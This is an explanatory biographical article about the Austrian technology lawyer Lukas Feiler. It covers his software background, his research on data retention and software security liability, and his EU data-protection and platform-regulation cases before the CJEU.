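# Lukas Feiler: Technology Lawyer and Commentator on the EU AI Act

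## From software developer to technology lawyer in Vienna

Lukas Feiler is an Austrian lawyer who heads the technology practice of the international law firm Baker McKenzie in Vienna. He wrote software for years before turning to law on data protection, artificial intelligence and online platforms, where he works mostly on disputes. Readers interested in AI law are most likely to come across his name on a 500-page commentary on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Feiler, Forgó and Nebel, 2025). He wrote it with Nikolaus Forgó of the University of Vienna and Michaela Nebel, also of Baker McKenzie.

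A legal commentary explains a law article by article, and lawyers and judges consult it when they have to interpret a particular article. Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2021) wrote an earlier commentary on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It reprints the law's articles and its recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, and explains the elements of each article. This second edition adds recent judgments and the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities.

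A legal commentary is not binding, so a judge may adopt or ignore its interpretation of an unclear phrase. But there are fewer judgments to consult instead when a law is new, and the AI Act dates only from 2024. The intended readers of *The EU AI Act* include lawyers, judges and businesses looking for initial guidance.

Most public information about Feiler's early career comes from short biographical notes that he wrote himself or that an employer, a university or a professional association put online. The notes agree on the main facts, but this is limited confirmation because Feiler is probably the original source for all of them. Where they differ on dates and titles, the older notes are usually more reliable because they were written closer to the events.

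### Programming and law, 2000–2011

Feiler (2011) wrote in *Information Security Law in the EU and the U.S.* that he worked as a software developer from 2000 to 2011, at companies in Vienna, Leeds and New York. Baker McKenzie's own profile of him, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, places this work "before his legal career" and adds that he was also a system administrator.

The two careers overlapped. According to Stanford University's *Lukas Feiler*, a profile from about 2010, he already had his law degree and was still working as a developer and administrator for Empowered Media, a New York company. He worked remotely, so the "New York" in his biographies refers at least partly to his employer's location.

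From 2002 to 2006, Feiler also taught at the SAE Institute in Vienna, covering web application development and TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. He was the lead developer of Query2XML, an open-source tool that converts database query results into XML, a text format for structured data. The PHP Extension and Application Repository, a public library of reusable code for the programming language PHP, accepted the tool.

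Feiler was vice director of the European Center for E-Commerce and Internet Law in Vienna from 2005 to 2011, and in 2006 he interned at Wolf Theiss, a Vienna law firm to which he later returned. He started both roles before receiving his law degree from the University of Vienna in 2008. Stanford put "JD", the American law degree, after his name, but the Austrian title is Mag. iur. He also studied US internet and intellectual property law at Santa Clara University in California, though his biographies list no year or degree for those studies.

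In 2009 Feiler completed a traineeship in Brussels at the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. He worked in the "Internet; Network and Information Security" unit of the department then responsible for the information society and media. That year he also co-wrote a German-language book on surveillance technology and became a Systems Security Certified Practitioner (SSCP), a title awarded by the international organisation (ISC)². Lawyers seldom hold this qualification, which is for people who run and protect computer systems. He received his doctorate in law, again from the University of Vienna, in 2011.

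### The Stanford affiliations

In August 2009 Feiler became a fellow of the Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF). Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna School of Law jointly run the forum, which covers the law and policy of technology and business in the EU and the United States. The forum shares "work in progress" through a series of more than 130 working papers, catalogued in the University of Vienna's *TTLF Working Paper Series*. No. 131, by Amedeo Rizzo and Giorgio Hassan, compares regulating AI through liability for harm with regulating it according to risk. The forum also issues a newsletter, *Transatlantic Antitrust and IPR Developments*, and one 2023 issue covered the EU's rules on a common charger for electronic devices, among other topics.

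None of Feiler's biographies mentions duties, a stipend or a period of residence in California, so it is harder to establish what a fellow has to do. The best indication is his 2011 study of information security law, which appeared as No. 9 in the working paper series. The forum co-sponsored the project with Stanford's Center for E-Commerce and Europe Center, and a University of Vienna research grant supported it. Authors in the series are solely responsible for their content, so sponsorship did not mean endorsement. Feiler's Stanford profile from those years listed an address and a post in Vienna, so he could evidently hold the fellowship while living and working in Austria.

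Feiler had two connections to Stanford. Besides his fellowship at the forum, he had been a research affiliate of the Europe Center since November 2009, according to a note he wrote in 2011. The Europe Center is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, a Stanford research institute. Baker McKenzie's profile of Feiler dates the forum fellowship to 2009, as his note does, but lists a fellowship at the Freeman Spogli Institute under 2011 and does not mention the Europe Center. The firm may be referring to the same affiliation with a later date, or Feiler may have received a further appointment in 2011. November 2009 is the safer date for the start of the Europe Center affiliation.

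CEE Legal Matters' *Goreslavskaya, Hoffmanova, Feiler and Tokunova Promoted to Partner at Baker McKenzie*, a 2019 trade press report, more loosely calls him a former "visiting fellow at the Stanford Law School", which suggests a stay on campus that his own note does not mention. He also seems to still hold the fellowship, since *Lukas Feiler, CIPP/E*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the main professional body in the field, still describes him as a fellow of the forum.

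### From Wolf Theiss to Baker McKenzie

By 2011 Feiler was back at Wolf Theiss, now as an associate, a title Austrian firms also give to lawyers who are still training for the bar. Feiler was still training then, as Austria requires several years of practical experience before admission. Baker McKenzie gives 2014, six years after his degree, as the year he was admitted. In 2015 he added a second certification, the CIPP/E, which the IAPP awards for knowledge of European data protection law.

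He moved to Baker McKenzie sometime between 2011 and February 2018, when the firm's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), a client newsletter about employee data, gave his e-mail address there as a contact. The biographies do not give the exact year.

Feiler became a partner in Baker McKenzie's intellectual property and technology group on 1 July 2019, one of 81 new partners the firm announced that day (Baker McKenzie, 2019). By then he headed the intellectual property and IT team in Vienna, according to CEE Legal Matters. Baker McKenzie is an association of member law firms under Swiss law, and its legal notice lists Feiler as a partner in the Austrian member firm.

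The team has since changed its name, and his responsibilities have grown. He now heads the firm's Commercial, Data, IPTech and Trade practice in Vienna, leads the office's AI Desk, and belongs to the leadership team for data privacy and security across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The firm describes him as a specialist in technology litigation who also advises clients on compliance. Much of the litigation is for large technology companies, which matters when reading his books because they interpret the same kinds of rules that he argues over for clients. *Data privacy and data protection*, a ranking by the law firm directory Legal 500, places him among the leading partners in that field in Austria.

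Alongside his legal practice, Feiler lectures at the University of Vienna on AI law and on privacy law, both European and international, according to the IAPP. *Faculty Law*, from Sigmund Freud University Vienna, lists him as a lecturer at that university too, and includes smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, among his subjects at the University of Vienna. He also speaks to other practitioners. At an IAPP event in August 2025, he discussed how a company should report a security incident when three EU laws, on personal data, network security and the security of digital products, each have their own notification rules.

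### The EU law behind his work

Nearly all of these subjects fall under EU law, which comes mainly in two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies in Vienna and Lisbon face the same text. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws.

Until 2018, data protection was governed by Directive 95/46/EC, which each country carried out through its own statute. The GDPR, a regulation, has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced the directive, as Feiler, Forgo and Weigl (2018) explain in the first edition of their commentary, *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. The AI Act is also a regulation. A commentary on either law can therefore serve readers in every member state, whereas a commentary on a national statute is useful mainly in that country.

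Feiler spoke to the trade magazine CEE Legal Matters for *The Buzz in Austria* about the EU directive to protect whistleblowers. He said Austria was "very much behind the curve" in putting it into law. The Austrian draft did little more than the minimum, and it was still undecided whether the law would protect only people who report breaches of EU law or also those who report other compliance violations. Directives leave such choices to national lawmakers, so protection can differ between countries.

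Under the GDPR, the "controller" is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that collects its employees' bank details to pay them is a controller. A payroll company that does the calculations on the employer's instructions is a processor, which has narrower duties. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data, tell people how it uses their data, answer their requests for access, and report data breaches to the authority. So when someone brings a complaint or claims compensation, one of the first things to settle is often whether the defendant was the controller.

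Disputes over such terms usually start in national courts, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg has the final say on what EU law means. A national court that needs to know what an EU rule means can pause its case and send written questions to the CJEU, a procedure called a reference for a preliminary ruling. A court whose decision cannot be appealed must normally do so if the answer is unclear and the case depends on it. The CJEU interprets the rule but does not decide who wins. The national court then applies that interpretation to the facts, and other courts across the EU must also follow it.

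Feiler described one such reference in CEE Legal Matters. He was acting for two of three online platforms in a case before the Austrian Administrative Supreme Court. The court asked the CJEU how far a member state may regulate whole categories of platforms based in another member state, and what happens if it fails to notify the platform's home country. Feiler considered that procedural question "still highly relevant" because governments often neglect such notifications.

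National courts can use the same procedure to ask the CJEU whether an EU law is valid. Only the CJEU can strike one down, for instance when it finds that a directive violates fundamental rights.

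## Early research on data retention and insecure software

Four years before the CJEU struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006, Feiler argued that it was unlawful. The directive required telephone companies and internet access providers to store data about their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that national authorities could use it against serious crime. EU leaders had called for such a law after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. Providers had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long, through which service and with what equipment, and where a mobile phone was at the time. The directive did not allow them to store the content of calls or messages.

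In *The Legality of the Data Retention Directive*, Feiler (2010) tested the directive against the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which had become binding only in December 2009. The CJEU had already upheld the directive once, but Ireland had argued in that case only that the EU had adopted it under the wrong treaty article, so the Court had not yet examined whether it complied with fundamental rights.

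### Feiler's test of the directive

Feiler first argued that storing the data was enough to interfere with the two rights, even if no police officer ever looked at the data. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, had taken this view of stored personal data in *Amann v. Switzerland* and *Copland v. United Kingdom*. Retention was also mandatory, so member states could not carry out the directive without interfering with the rights.

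An interference can still be lawful if it has a basis in law that is precise enough for people to foresee its effects. Feiler found the rules clumsily drafted. For e-mail, providers had to record when a user logged in and out, although a user can send many messages in one session. But he accepted that the rules were precise enough, because someone who understood the technology could work out which data they covered. He also accepted their public purpose, since the EU treaties recognise the fight against serious crime as a common aim.

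The next step is to assess suitability, or whether a measure can help achieve its aim. Some critics had said that searching so much data would take 50 to 100 years. Feiler replied that computers can search a properly indexed database quickly. Another objection was that criminals could easily avoid retention. He agreed, but a measure fails this step only if it is "manifestly" unsuitable.

A measure is necessary only if no milder one would work as well. Feiler considered two alternatives, monitoring a particular suspect and "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a provider to preserve specific data it already holds. Both require the police to know of a crime or a suspect first. The directive's aims included detecting crimes, so Feiler concluded that neither could replace general retention.

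He found the two-year maximum harder to judge because there were no studies of how often investigators needed older data. He assumed that data become less useful with age but never entirely useless. Some serious crime might always justify keeping them a little longer, so the necessity test could not set a limit. He therefore assessed the retention period at the last step, proportionality in the strict sense, which weighs the harm to rights against the benefit. He concluded that the directive failed this step on three grounds.

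The first was limited effectiveness. Feiler interpreted "Internet e-mail" according to the technical standards for e-mail, which excludes messages people write in a web browser. Social networks, instant messaging and file sharing also fell outside the rules. People could get around the rules by leaving each other messages in the drafts folder of a shared webmail account, or by using prepaid phones, internet cafés or Tor, which sends traffic through three relays so that no single relay reveals both the user and the destination.

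Much of this argument depends on Feiler's narrow reading of "e-mail". If a court had counted webmail as e-mail, the directive would have covered more communications and been both more effective and more intrusive. Feiler defended his reading on practical grounds, arguing that webmail has no standard format, so a provider's filter would stop working whenever a site changed its design and would sometimes store the content of messages by mistake.

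The second ground was the severity of the interference. The directive covered everyone, whether or not the police suspected them of anything, and the data could reveal a great deal about them. An e-mail to Alcoholics Anonymous suggests a drinking problem even if nobody reads the message. Location data can indicate which people went on holiday together.

Feiler was especially concerned about software that searches a whole population's data for suspicious patterns. If 100 of the EU's 500 million people were terrorists, a program that missed 1% of terrorists and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 99 terrorists and about 5 million innocent people. The chance that a flagged person was a terrorist would be roughly 1 in 50,000. Many people would guess 99%, because they overlook how rare terrorists are. Even a program that flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about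 5,000 false alarms along with its 99 correct ones.

The directive did not require anyone to run such a program and left member states to decide how their authorities would use the data. Feiler thought that possible uses still counted towards severity, and he noted that the European Commission was already funding research into related systems. The calculation is a strong argument against mass screening, but a weaker one against storing data so that the police can look up a known suspect.

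His third ground was weak protection against abuse. Providers had to secure the data and delete most of them when the retention period ended, but he doubted that national authorities could check every provider. New EU rules would let authorities order security audits and would require telecoms providers to tell customers about breaches, but member states had until May 2011 to adopt them. There was also little protection against misuse by the police, because the EU's data protection directive did not apply to law enforcement.

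### The judgment in Digital Rights Ireland

Feiler expected the Irish High Court to refer the question to the CJEU in a case brought by the civil rights organisation Digital Rights Ireland. The High Court agreed to do so in May 2010, but its questions took another two years to reach the CJEU, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*. The Austrian Constitutional Court, which was hearing challenges from the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals, sent similar questions.

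On 8 April 2014 the CJEU declared the directive invalid. Papademetriou (2014) explained in *European Union*, written for the US Law Library of Congress, that the directive was void from the start because the Court did not limit the ruling's temporal effect.

The Court agreed with Feiler that retention alone interfered with both rights, that the directive served a legitimate aim, and that it was suitable. But it held that the directive failed the necessity test, which Feiler thought it had passed, because EU lawmakers had not limited such a serious interference to what was strictly necessary. The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to serious crime and those with a duty of professional secrecy. It set no objective criteria for police access and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. It also did not tie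 the length of storage to how useful each type of data was. The Court also found the security rules inadequate, partly because providers could store the data outside the EU.

Several of these points appear in Feiler's article, but he used them differently. He treated the directive's blanket coverage as a reason the harm outweighed the benefit, whereas the Court treated it as a failure to limit the harm. They differed more on police access. Feiler noted that the directive set no conditions for it, but explained this by the EU's lack of power over national law enforcement. The Court considered the missing conditions a defect in the directive itself.

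Two of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government had also argued that people could circumvent data retention. The Court replied, much as Feiler had when assessing suitability, that these workarounds made the directive less effective but not unsuitable. Feiler counted the workarounds again when he finally weighed the directive's benefit against its harm, but the Court never carried out that weighing as a separate step.

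Lawmakers could answer many of the Court's objections with a narrower law that requires a judge's approval for access to the data. Under Feiler's reasoning, they would still have to show that the remaining benefit was worth the harm, given how easily criminals could avoid retention.

The case also concerned freedom of expression, one of the three Charter rights listed in *CJEU* (2014), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' record of the judgment. Feiler had not examined that right, and the Court did not need to rule on it. The outcome matched his conclusion, but nothing in the judgment suggests that his article influenced it. When he wrote the article, constitutional courts in Germany and Romania had already struck down their countries' data retention laws.

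### Insecure software and who bears the risk

In his 2011 doctoral thesis, also published as a book, Feiler turned from state surveillance to information security in general. He compared how well EU law, US federal law and the laws of California and New York reduced the risk that someone would steal information, alter it or block access to it.

Security professionals often express such a risk as an annual expected loss, which is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the cost of one incident. If a company expects a €100,000 breach once every five years, the result is €20,000 a year. Feiler thought this formula looked more objective than it was, since companies rarely have reliable figures for either number. It is also of little use for understanding how a law changes the risk. He instead distinguished four things a law can do with a risk.

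Lawmakers can reduce a risk (mitigation), for example by requiring companies to encrypt data or by punishing attackers. They can remove its source (avoidance), for example by prohibiting companies from keeping certain data, which then cannot be stolen from them. They can make someone else bear the cost (transfer), usually through liability. Or they can leave the risk where it is (retention, which here does not mean storing data).

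Feiler then identified four fundamental challenges, including the imperfection of technology and of people. Experts estimated that even careful developers left about one security flaw in every 1,000 lines of code, and Windows Vista had 55 million lines. People fall for tricks such as a link to "arnazon.com" and judge probabilities poorly.

The remaining two challenges were economic. Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay more for security. The economist George Akerlof called this kind of market, in which bad products drive out good ones, a "market for lemons". In addition, the company best able to reduce a risk often does not suffer the damage. For example, a software manufacturer can fix a flaw, but an attacker who exploits it harms the manufacturer's customers.

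Feiler concluded that neither EU nor US law fully met any of the four challenges. Software manufacturers faced almost no security requirements, except for medical devices and certain products for electronic signatures. Lawmakers instead told companies that used the software to protect themselves against its flaws. Many of his proposals therefore relied on risk transfer, to give manufacturers and service providers a financial reason to improve security.

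### A warranty against known vulnerabilities

His main proposal for software was a legally required warranty from manufacturers to consumers. Software would count as defective if it contained any publicly known security vulnerability, including one that became known after the sale. The manufacturer would have to release an update that fixes the vulnerability within a reasonable time, or consumers could claim back part of the price.

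Feiler preferred a partial refund to ordinary damages, which he thought would transfer either too much risk to manufacturers or too little. Insecure software rarely injures people or damages property, but it can cause enormous financial losses. Estimates for the Blaster worm of 2003 ranged from $2 billion to $10 billion. If every victim could recover such losses, manufacturers might be unable to insure themselves, but if nobody could, they would bear hardly any risk. A partial refund would place a moderate risk on manufacturers, who could avoid paying it by issuing patches in time.

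The warranty would last for two years after the last delivery of the software to any consumer, but no more than three years after the manufacturer's last delivery to a dealer. Suppose the manufacturer made its last delivery to a dealer on 1 March 2012. If a consumer bought the last copy on 1 June 2012, the warranty would end on 1 June 2014. If the dealer sold that copy only on 1 December 2014, the two-year rule would extend the warranty to December 2016, but the cap would end it on 1 March 2015. The cap would stop dealers from prolonging the warranty by holding back a few copies, but it would leave the last buyer in the second case with only three months of protection.

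The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of software and connected devices, has a similar aim. Its main obligations, which apply from 11 December 2027, require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to provide free security updates. As Feiler had proposed, the rules cover commercial software that people get for free. Manufacturers may support only the newest version of a program if users can upgrade to it for free, which resembles another of his suggestions.

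The Act goes further on how long manufacturers must support a product, normally requiring at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less time. But its standard is narrower, because a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. Enforcement also differs in that authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives consumers no right to a refund.

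A different law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, entitles consumers to a price reduction if they paid for software and do not receive the security updates they are due. They must claim the reduction from the seller. Feiler wanted them to claim it from the manufacturer, which can actually write the patch.

### Software as a product

Feiler also proposed treating standard software as a "product" under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. He wanted to remove the directive's €500 deductible for property damage too. He expected these changes to matter in only a few cases, since most losses from insecure software are purely financial.

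The 2024 Product Liability Directive includes both changes. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. It expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. In some respects the directive goes further than Feiler did. People can claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally, and manufacturers may be liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The directive still does not cover purely financial losses, which Feiler wanted his warranty to cover.

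AI systems count as software under the new directive, and their providers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a system's complexity makes it very difficult for a victim to prove what went wrong, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided the victim can show that this is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove it. Feiler's thesis had no comparable rules for AI.

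### A public register of breaches

Feiler's proposals on transparency addressed the market for lemons. In *Regulating Information Security in the EU and the U.S.*, an undated research project listed by Stanford, he argued that existing breach notices had the wrong purpose because they helped people react after a breach, for instance by changing a password, but not choose a safer company beforehand. He wanted "targeted transparency", which means giving buyers information they can use when making a decision.

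The thesis proposed a public online register of data breaches across the EU. A company would have to report a breach whether or not it was likely to cause harm, because any breach is evidence about the company's security. The company would be exempt if it proved that its safeguards had worked, for example because the stolen data were encrypted and the thief did not have the key. An EU agency would convert the reports into a simple grade for each company. Feiler also proposed that software manufacturers be required to display a similar grade for their software before a download or purchase.

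Feiler did not want the software grade to depend only on the number of vulnerabilities. In 2006, 45 severe vulnerabilities were reported in Firefox and 35 in Internet Explorer. But Internet Explorer users spent 284 days of that year without a patch for a known critical vulnerability, compared with nine days for Firefox users. The time without a patch was therefore a better guide to the risk.

Companies are harder to grade accurately. A company that searches carefully for breaches will find and report more of them than one that does not look, so it may receive a worse grade. Feiler acknowledged that the measure would be imperfect, but thought even a rough one would help because consumers had so little information.

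The GDPR contains only part of this proposal. Controllers in every sector must report breaches to the authority, normally within 72 hours, and processors must inform the controller. But a controller does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, and it must tell the people affected only if the risk is high. The GDPR also does not require a public register or grades. Its breach rules therefore mainly serve the purpose Feiler had criticised, reacting to a breach.

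The Cyber Resilience Act is similar in this respect. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, but the reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers will at least have to tell buyers, at the time of purchase, when support for a product ends.

### Collective redress

A partial refund for unpatched software might be only a few euros, and hardly anyone would go to court for that. Feiler therefore regarded collective redress, a procedure for pursuing many small claims together, as essential to his other proposals. The United States had class actions, but EU law had no equivalent. He urged the EU to consider an opt-out system for product liability and warranty claims, in which a case covers all affected consumers except those who withdraw.

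The EU adopted the Representative Actions Directive in 2020, and its rules have applied since June 2023. Consumer organisations and other approved bodies can now seek compensation for groups of consumers under a list of EU laws that includes the GDPR and the rules on product liability. The Cyber Resilience Act contains a provision adding it to that list.

Member states may choose between opt-in and opt-out, so the directive permits Feiler's preferred system without requiring it. Consumers who live in another member state must always opt in. A consumer organisation that sues over a program sold across Europe may therefore have to recruit foreign claimants one by one, even in a country with an opt-out system. Feiler recommended strong collective redress as a researcher and has since defended companies against collective claims.

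## Court cases for technology companies and public authorities

Feiler's best-documented cases are two that the Austrian Administrative Supreme Court referred to the CJEU. In one, his firm represented Google and TikTok against an Austrian law on online platforms. In the other, it represented a regional government office that had used health records to send vaccination letters. Lawyers argue for their clients' interests, so the positions his firm took in court are not evidence of Feiler's own views.

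### The Austrian Communication Platforms Act

Austria adopted the Communication Platforms Act in December 2020, in response to a rise in insults, false claims and death threats online. Large platforms had to let users report allegedly illegal content, review those reports and regularly publish an account of how they handled them. They also had to appoint someone responsible for compliance and help fund the regulator, KommAustria, which could fine them up to €10 million. The government knew that the European Commission was planning an EU-wide law, which became the Digital Services Act (DSA), but thought the problem too urgent to wait.

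Google, Meta and TikTok offered their services in Austria through companies in Ireland. They argued that the Act could not apply to them because of the country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under this principle, an online provider mainly has to follow the rules of the EU state where it is established, even when it serves customers elsewhere.

Another state may intervene only if its measure is proportionate and concerns "a given" online service that harms or seriously endangers public policy, public health, public security or consumers. The intervening state must first ask the provider's home state to act. If the home state does too little, the intervening state must notify it and the Commission before taking the measure. In urgent cases, it may act first and notify them as soon as possible afterwards.

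In 2021 the three companies asked KommAustria to confirm that the Act did not apply to them, and it refused. According to *TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2024/6/6 W282 2241960-1* (2024), a later ruling by Austria's Federal Administrative Court in Meta's case, the regulator accepted that Meta was established in Ireland but relied on the exception. KommAustria reasoned that the Act placed a concrete duty on particular services, including Meta's.

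The Federal Administrative Court had rejected the companies' appeals in September 2021 on another ground. In its view, the Act was only a legal basis for later measures against individual platforms, and those measures would have to meet the directive's conditions. The companies replied that, even without such measures, they already had to set up a complaints procedure, write reports and help pay for the regulator.

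The Administrative Supreme Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2022), sent the CJEU three questions. It first asked whether a law covering a whole category of services can count as a measure concerning "a given" service, or whether the exception requires a decision about a particular platform. It also asked whether a state loses the right to apply an urgent measure if it never sends the notification due afterwards. The last question concerned a separate directive with its own country-of-origin rule for video-sharing platforms. Google and TikTok claimed this rule protected the comments under videos as well as the videos.

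Baker McKenzie represented both of those companies, while Meta had a different lawyer. CEE Legal Matters' *Baker McKenzie Represents Google Before CJEU* lists Feiler among the six lawyers on the firm's team.

### The ruling and the firm's account of it

Before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rules, an advocate general may give it an independent, non-binding opinion. At the court's request, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2023) dealt only with the first question. Szpunar noted that the question would still matter under the DSA, which kept both the country-of-origin principle and the exception.

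On 9 November 2023 the CJEU held that the exception does not cover general and abstract measures that apply without distinction to every provider in a category. Allowing Austria to impose such rules would encroach on Ireland's powers and undermine trust between member states, according to the court's press release, *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). Subjecting providers to different laws in different countries would also bring back the obstacles the directive was meant to remove, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary.

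The notification procedure supports this reading, since a state cannot ask a provider's home state to act without knowing who the provider is. The Court did not answer the other two questions, so it left open what happens when a state fails to send a notification after an urgent measure.

In its profile of Feiler, Baker McKenzie describes the case as the first to establish that a provider's home state has "exclusive authority" to regulate it. This goes further than the ruling, because other member states can still take measures against a particular service if they meet the conditions. Taxation, data protection and gambling also fall outside the directive, and copyright and consumer contracts are exempt from the principle of home-state regulation.

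Feiler and three colleagues listed these exceptions in Baker McKenzie's *CJEU Curtails EU Member States' Regulatory Powers over Online Services*. Their article is more accurate than the profile because it explains that states may restrict a foreign service if they meet "very specific requirements". But it also says the Court "declared" the Austrian Act inapplicable to providers based in Ireland, when the CJEU only interpreted the directive and the Austrian courts had to apply that interpretation to the Act. The result was almost certain, since national courts must set aside national law that conflicts with directly effective EU law. In June 2024 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht annulled KommAustria's decision against Meta.

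The DSA is a better explanation for the Act's repeal than the ruling, which the directory Legal 500 credits with "leading to" it. The Austrian government had presented the Act from the start as a temporary solution until EU rules arrived. According to the notes to a government bill, published by the Austrian Parliament, the Act would no longer be applicable once the DSA applied in full on 17 February 2024. The Act's last day in force was 16 February. The ruling may have freed the Irish companies from the Act a few months earlier.

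KommAustria had begun proceedings to charge Meta a contribution to its budget, but paused them until the CJEU ruled. Feiler and his colleagues thought that platforms that had already paid might be able to claim refunds from the Austrian state.

### Feiler's views on platform regulation

The same article is also the best evidence of Feiler's views on national platform laws, although he wrote it with three colleagues and it discloses that the firm had acted for Google. The four lawyers welcomed the ruling as protection against fragmentation of the EU's digital market and hoped it would "curtail Member States' appetite to regulate online service providers".

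Their examples of fragmentation range from Germany's Network Enforcement Act to Hungarian efforts to restrict LGBTQ+ content. These laws have different aims, but the article objects to each country making its own rules, whatever the content. Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act is an odd example, because the country-of-origin principle allows Ireland to regulate providers established there.

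The principle spares a small online service from learning 27 sets of rules. It also makes users in Austria dependent on authorities in Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters. The DSA reduces this tension by setting common rules and letting the Commission supervise the largest platforms directly.

That has created a new kind of dispute for Feiler's practice. He represents a "very large online platform" before the EU's General Court, where companies can challenge Commission decisions. The DSA uses that term for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Baker McKenzie does not name the platform or say which decision it is contesting.

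### The Tyrol vaccination letters

In late 2021 the Austrian region of Tyrol wanted to raise its COVID-19 vaccination rate. A contractor used a patient index to list every adult with a Tyrolean address, then removed those recorded as vaccinated in the central vaccination register. The regional government's office wrote to the rest, offering them reserved appointments at a particular vaccination site.

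One recipient complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The office, which is the regional government's administrative staff, identified itself to the authority as the controller. In August 2022 the authority found that the office had no right to use the vaccination register in this way. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in February 2023. It added that vaccination status is health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, and that none of the exceptions applied. Baker McKenzie represented the office in its appeal.

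The Administrative Supreme Court doubted in its order that the office was the controller, reasoning that the office had only drafted the plan and that the regional governor had decided why and how to use the data (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). But the GDPR allows national law to name a controller when that law sets the purposes and means of the processing. A 2018 Tyrolean statute names the office as controller for the region's data processing in general.

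The court therefore asked the CJEU whether such a statute is compatible with the GDPR if the office has no legal personality, meaning it cannot have its own rights and duties. The statute also did not refer to any particular use of data, and the office had not made the decision in this case.

A controller has to correct and delete data, answer requests and pay compensation, so people gain little protection if the named body cannot do these things. On the other hand, the GDPR's definition of a controller includes any "other body" alongside legal persons, and those words might be superfluous if every controller needed legal personality. When the statute was still a draft, the Austrian government's constitutional lawyers had also objected to its breadth, warning that such a general rule would not make clear who was responsible for a particular use of data.

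The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that national law may name such an office as controller if the office can fulfil a controller's duties under that law and the law determines, at least implicitly, the scope of the processing for which the office is responsible. The law does not have to list each operation and its purpose.

This made it harder for the office to avoid responsibility by arguing that the governor had made the decision. The Austrian court still had to check the two conditions, and the CJEU did not decide whether the letters were lawful.

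The answer also mattered for other cases. Baker McKenzie lists this case as part of its GDPR litigation for two Austrian regional governments, which it says comprises 900 separate proceedings. If the office had not been the controller, people who had complained about it might have complained against the wrong party. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht paused at least one similar case until the office's appeal was decided.

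A document from the Austrian Parliament on changes to the country's health-data law cites the February 2023 judgment as an example of stricter case law. The changes were meant to give authorities better legal powers to use health data so that electronic health services could keep running smoothly.

### Schrems, noyb and mass claims

Baker McKenzie says Feiler has represented clients in more than 25 "high-profile" cases against Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. Schrems is an Austrian lawyer and privacy activist. His legal challenges led the CJEU to strike down two arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, one in 2015 and the other in 2020. noyb, based in Vienna, brings complaints and lawsuits over alleged breaches of the GDPR.

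In one case, Feiler represents a technology company that Schrems and other claimants are suing for compensation for non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control over personal data. They also claim unjust enrichment, which concerns what the company gained from using the data rather than what the claimants lost.

The CJEU's case law on non-material damage helps both claimants and defendants. In *Österreichische Post*, a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. A defendant can therefore insist that each claimant prove actual damage, which makes mass claims slow and expensive. But the Court also held that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A company therefore cannot defeat a claim just by showing that the harm was minor, and small awards to thousands of claimants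 can add up to a large sum.

Baker McKenzie calls mass data privacy litigation a key growth area and says it is developing software to automate such cases, in a text that the directory Chambers publishes on its behalf. These statements describe the firm's business plans and do not show whether Feiler still believes, as he did in 2011, that consumers need strong collective redress.

According to Chambers, the firm also advised the Austrian newspaper DER STANDARD on an appeal against a decision of the data protection authority about the newspaper's cookie consent banner. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, so disputes about such banners often concern whether readers have a real chance to refuse, and whether they can accept one use of their data without accepting all the others. The outcome can affect a newspaper's income, because advertisers pay more for advertisements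 based on readers' data.

### Explaining an algorithm that detects money laundering

Feiler also represents a global financial company in a dispute over an AI system that detects possible money laundering. The claimant wants the company to disclose the system's logic. Baker McKenzie does not name the parties or the legal basis, but the claim probably relies on the GDPR's right of access. This right lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means.

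The company might reply that its system does not make decisions. If the software only flags a suspicious payment and an employee then investigates, the employee may be making the decision. The CJEU weakened this defence in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a bank that blocks nearly every account its software flags.

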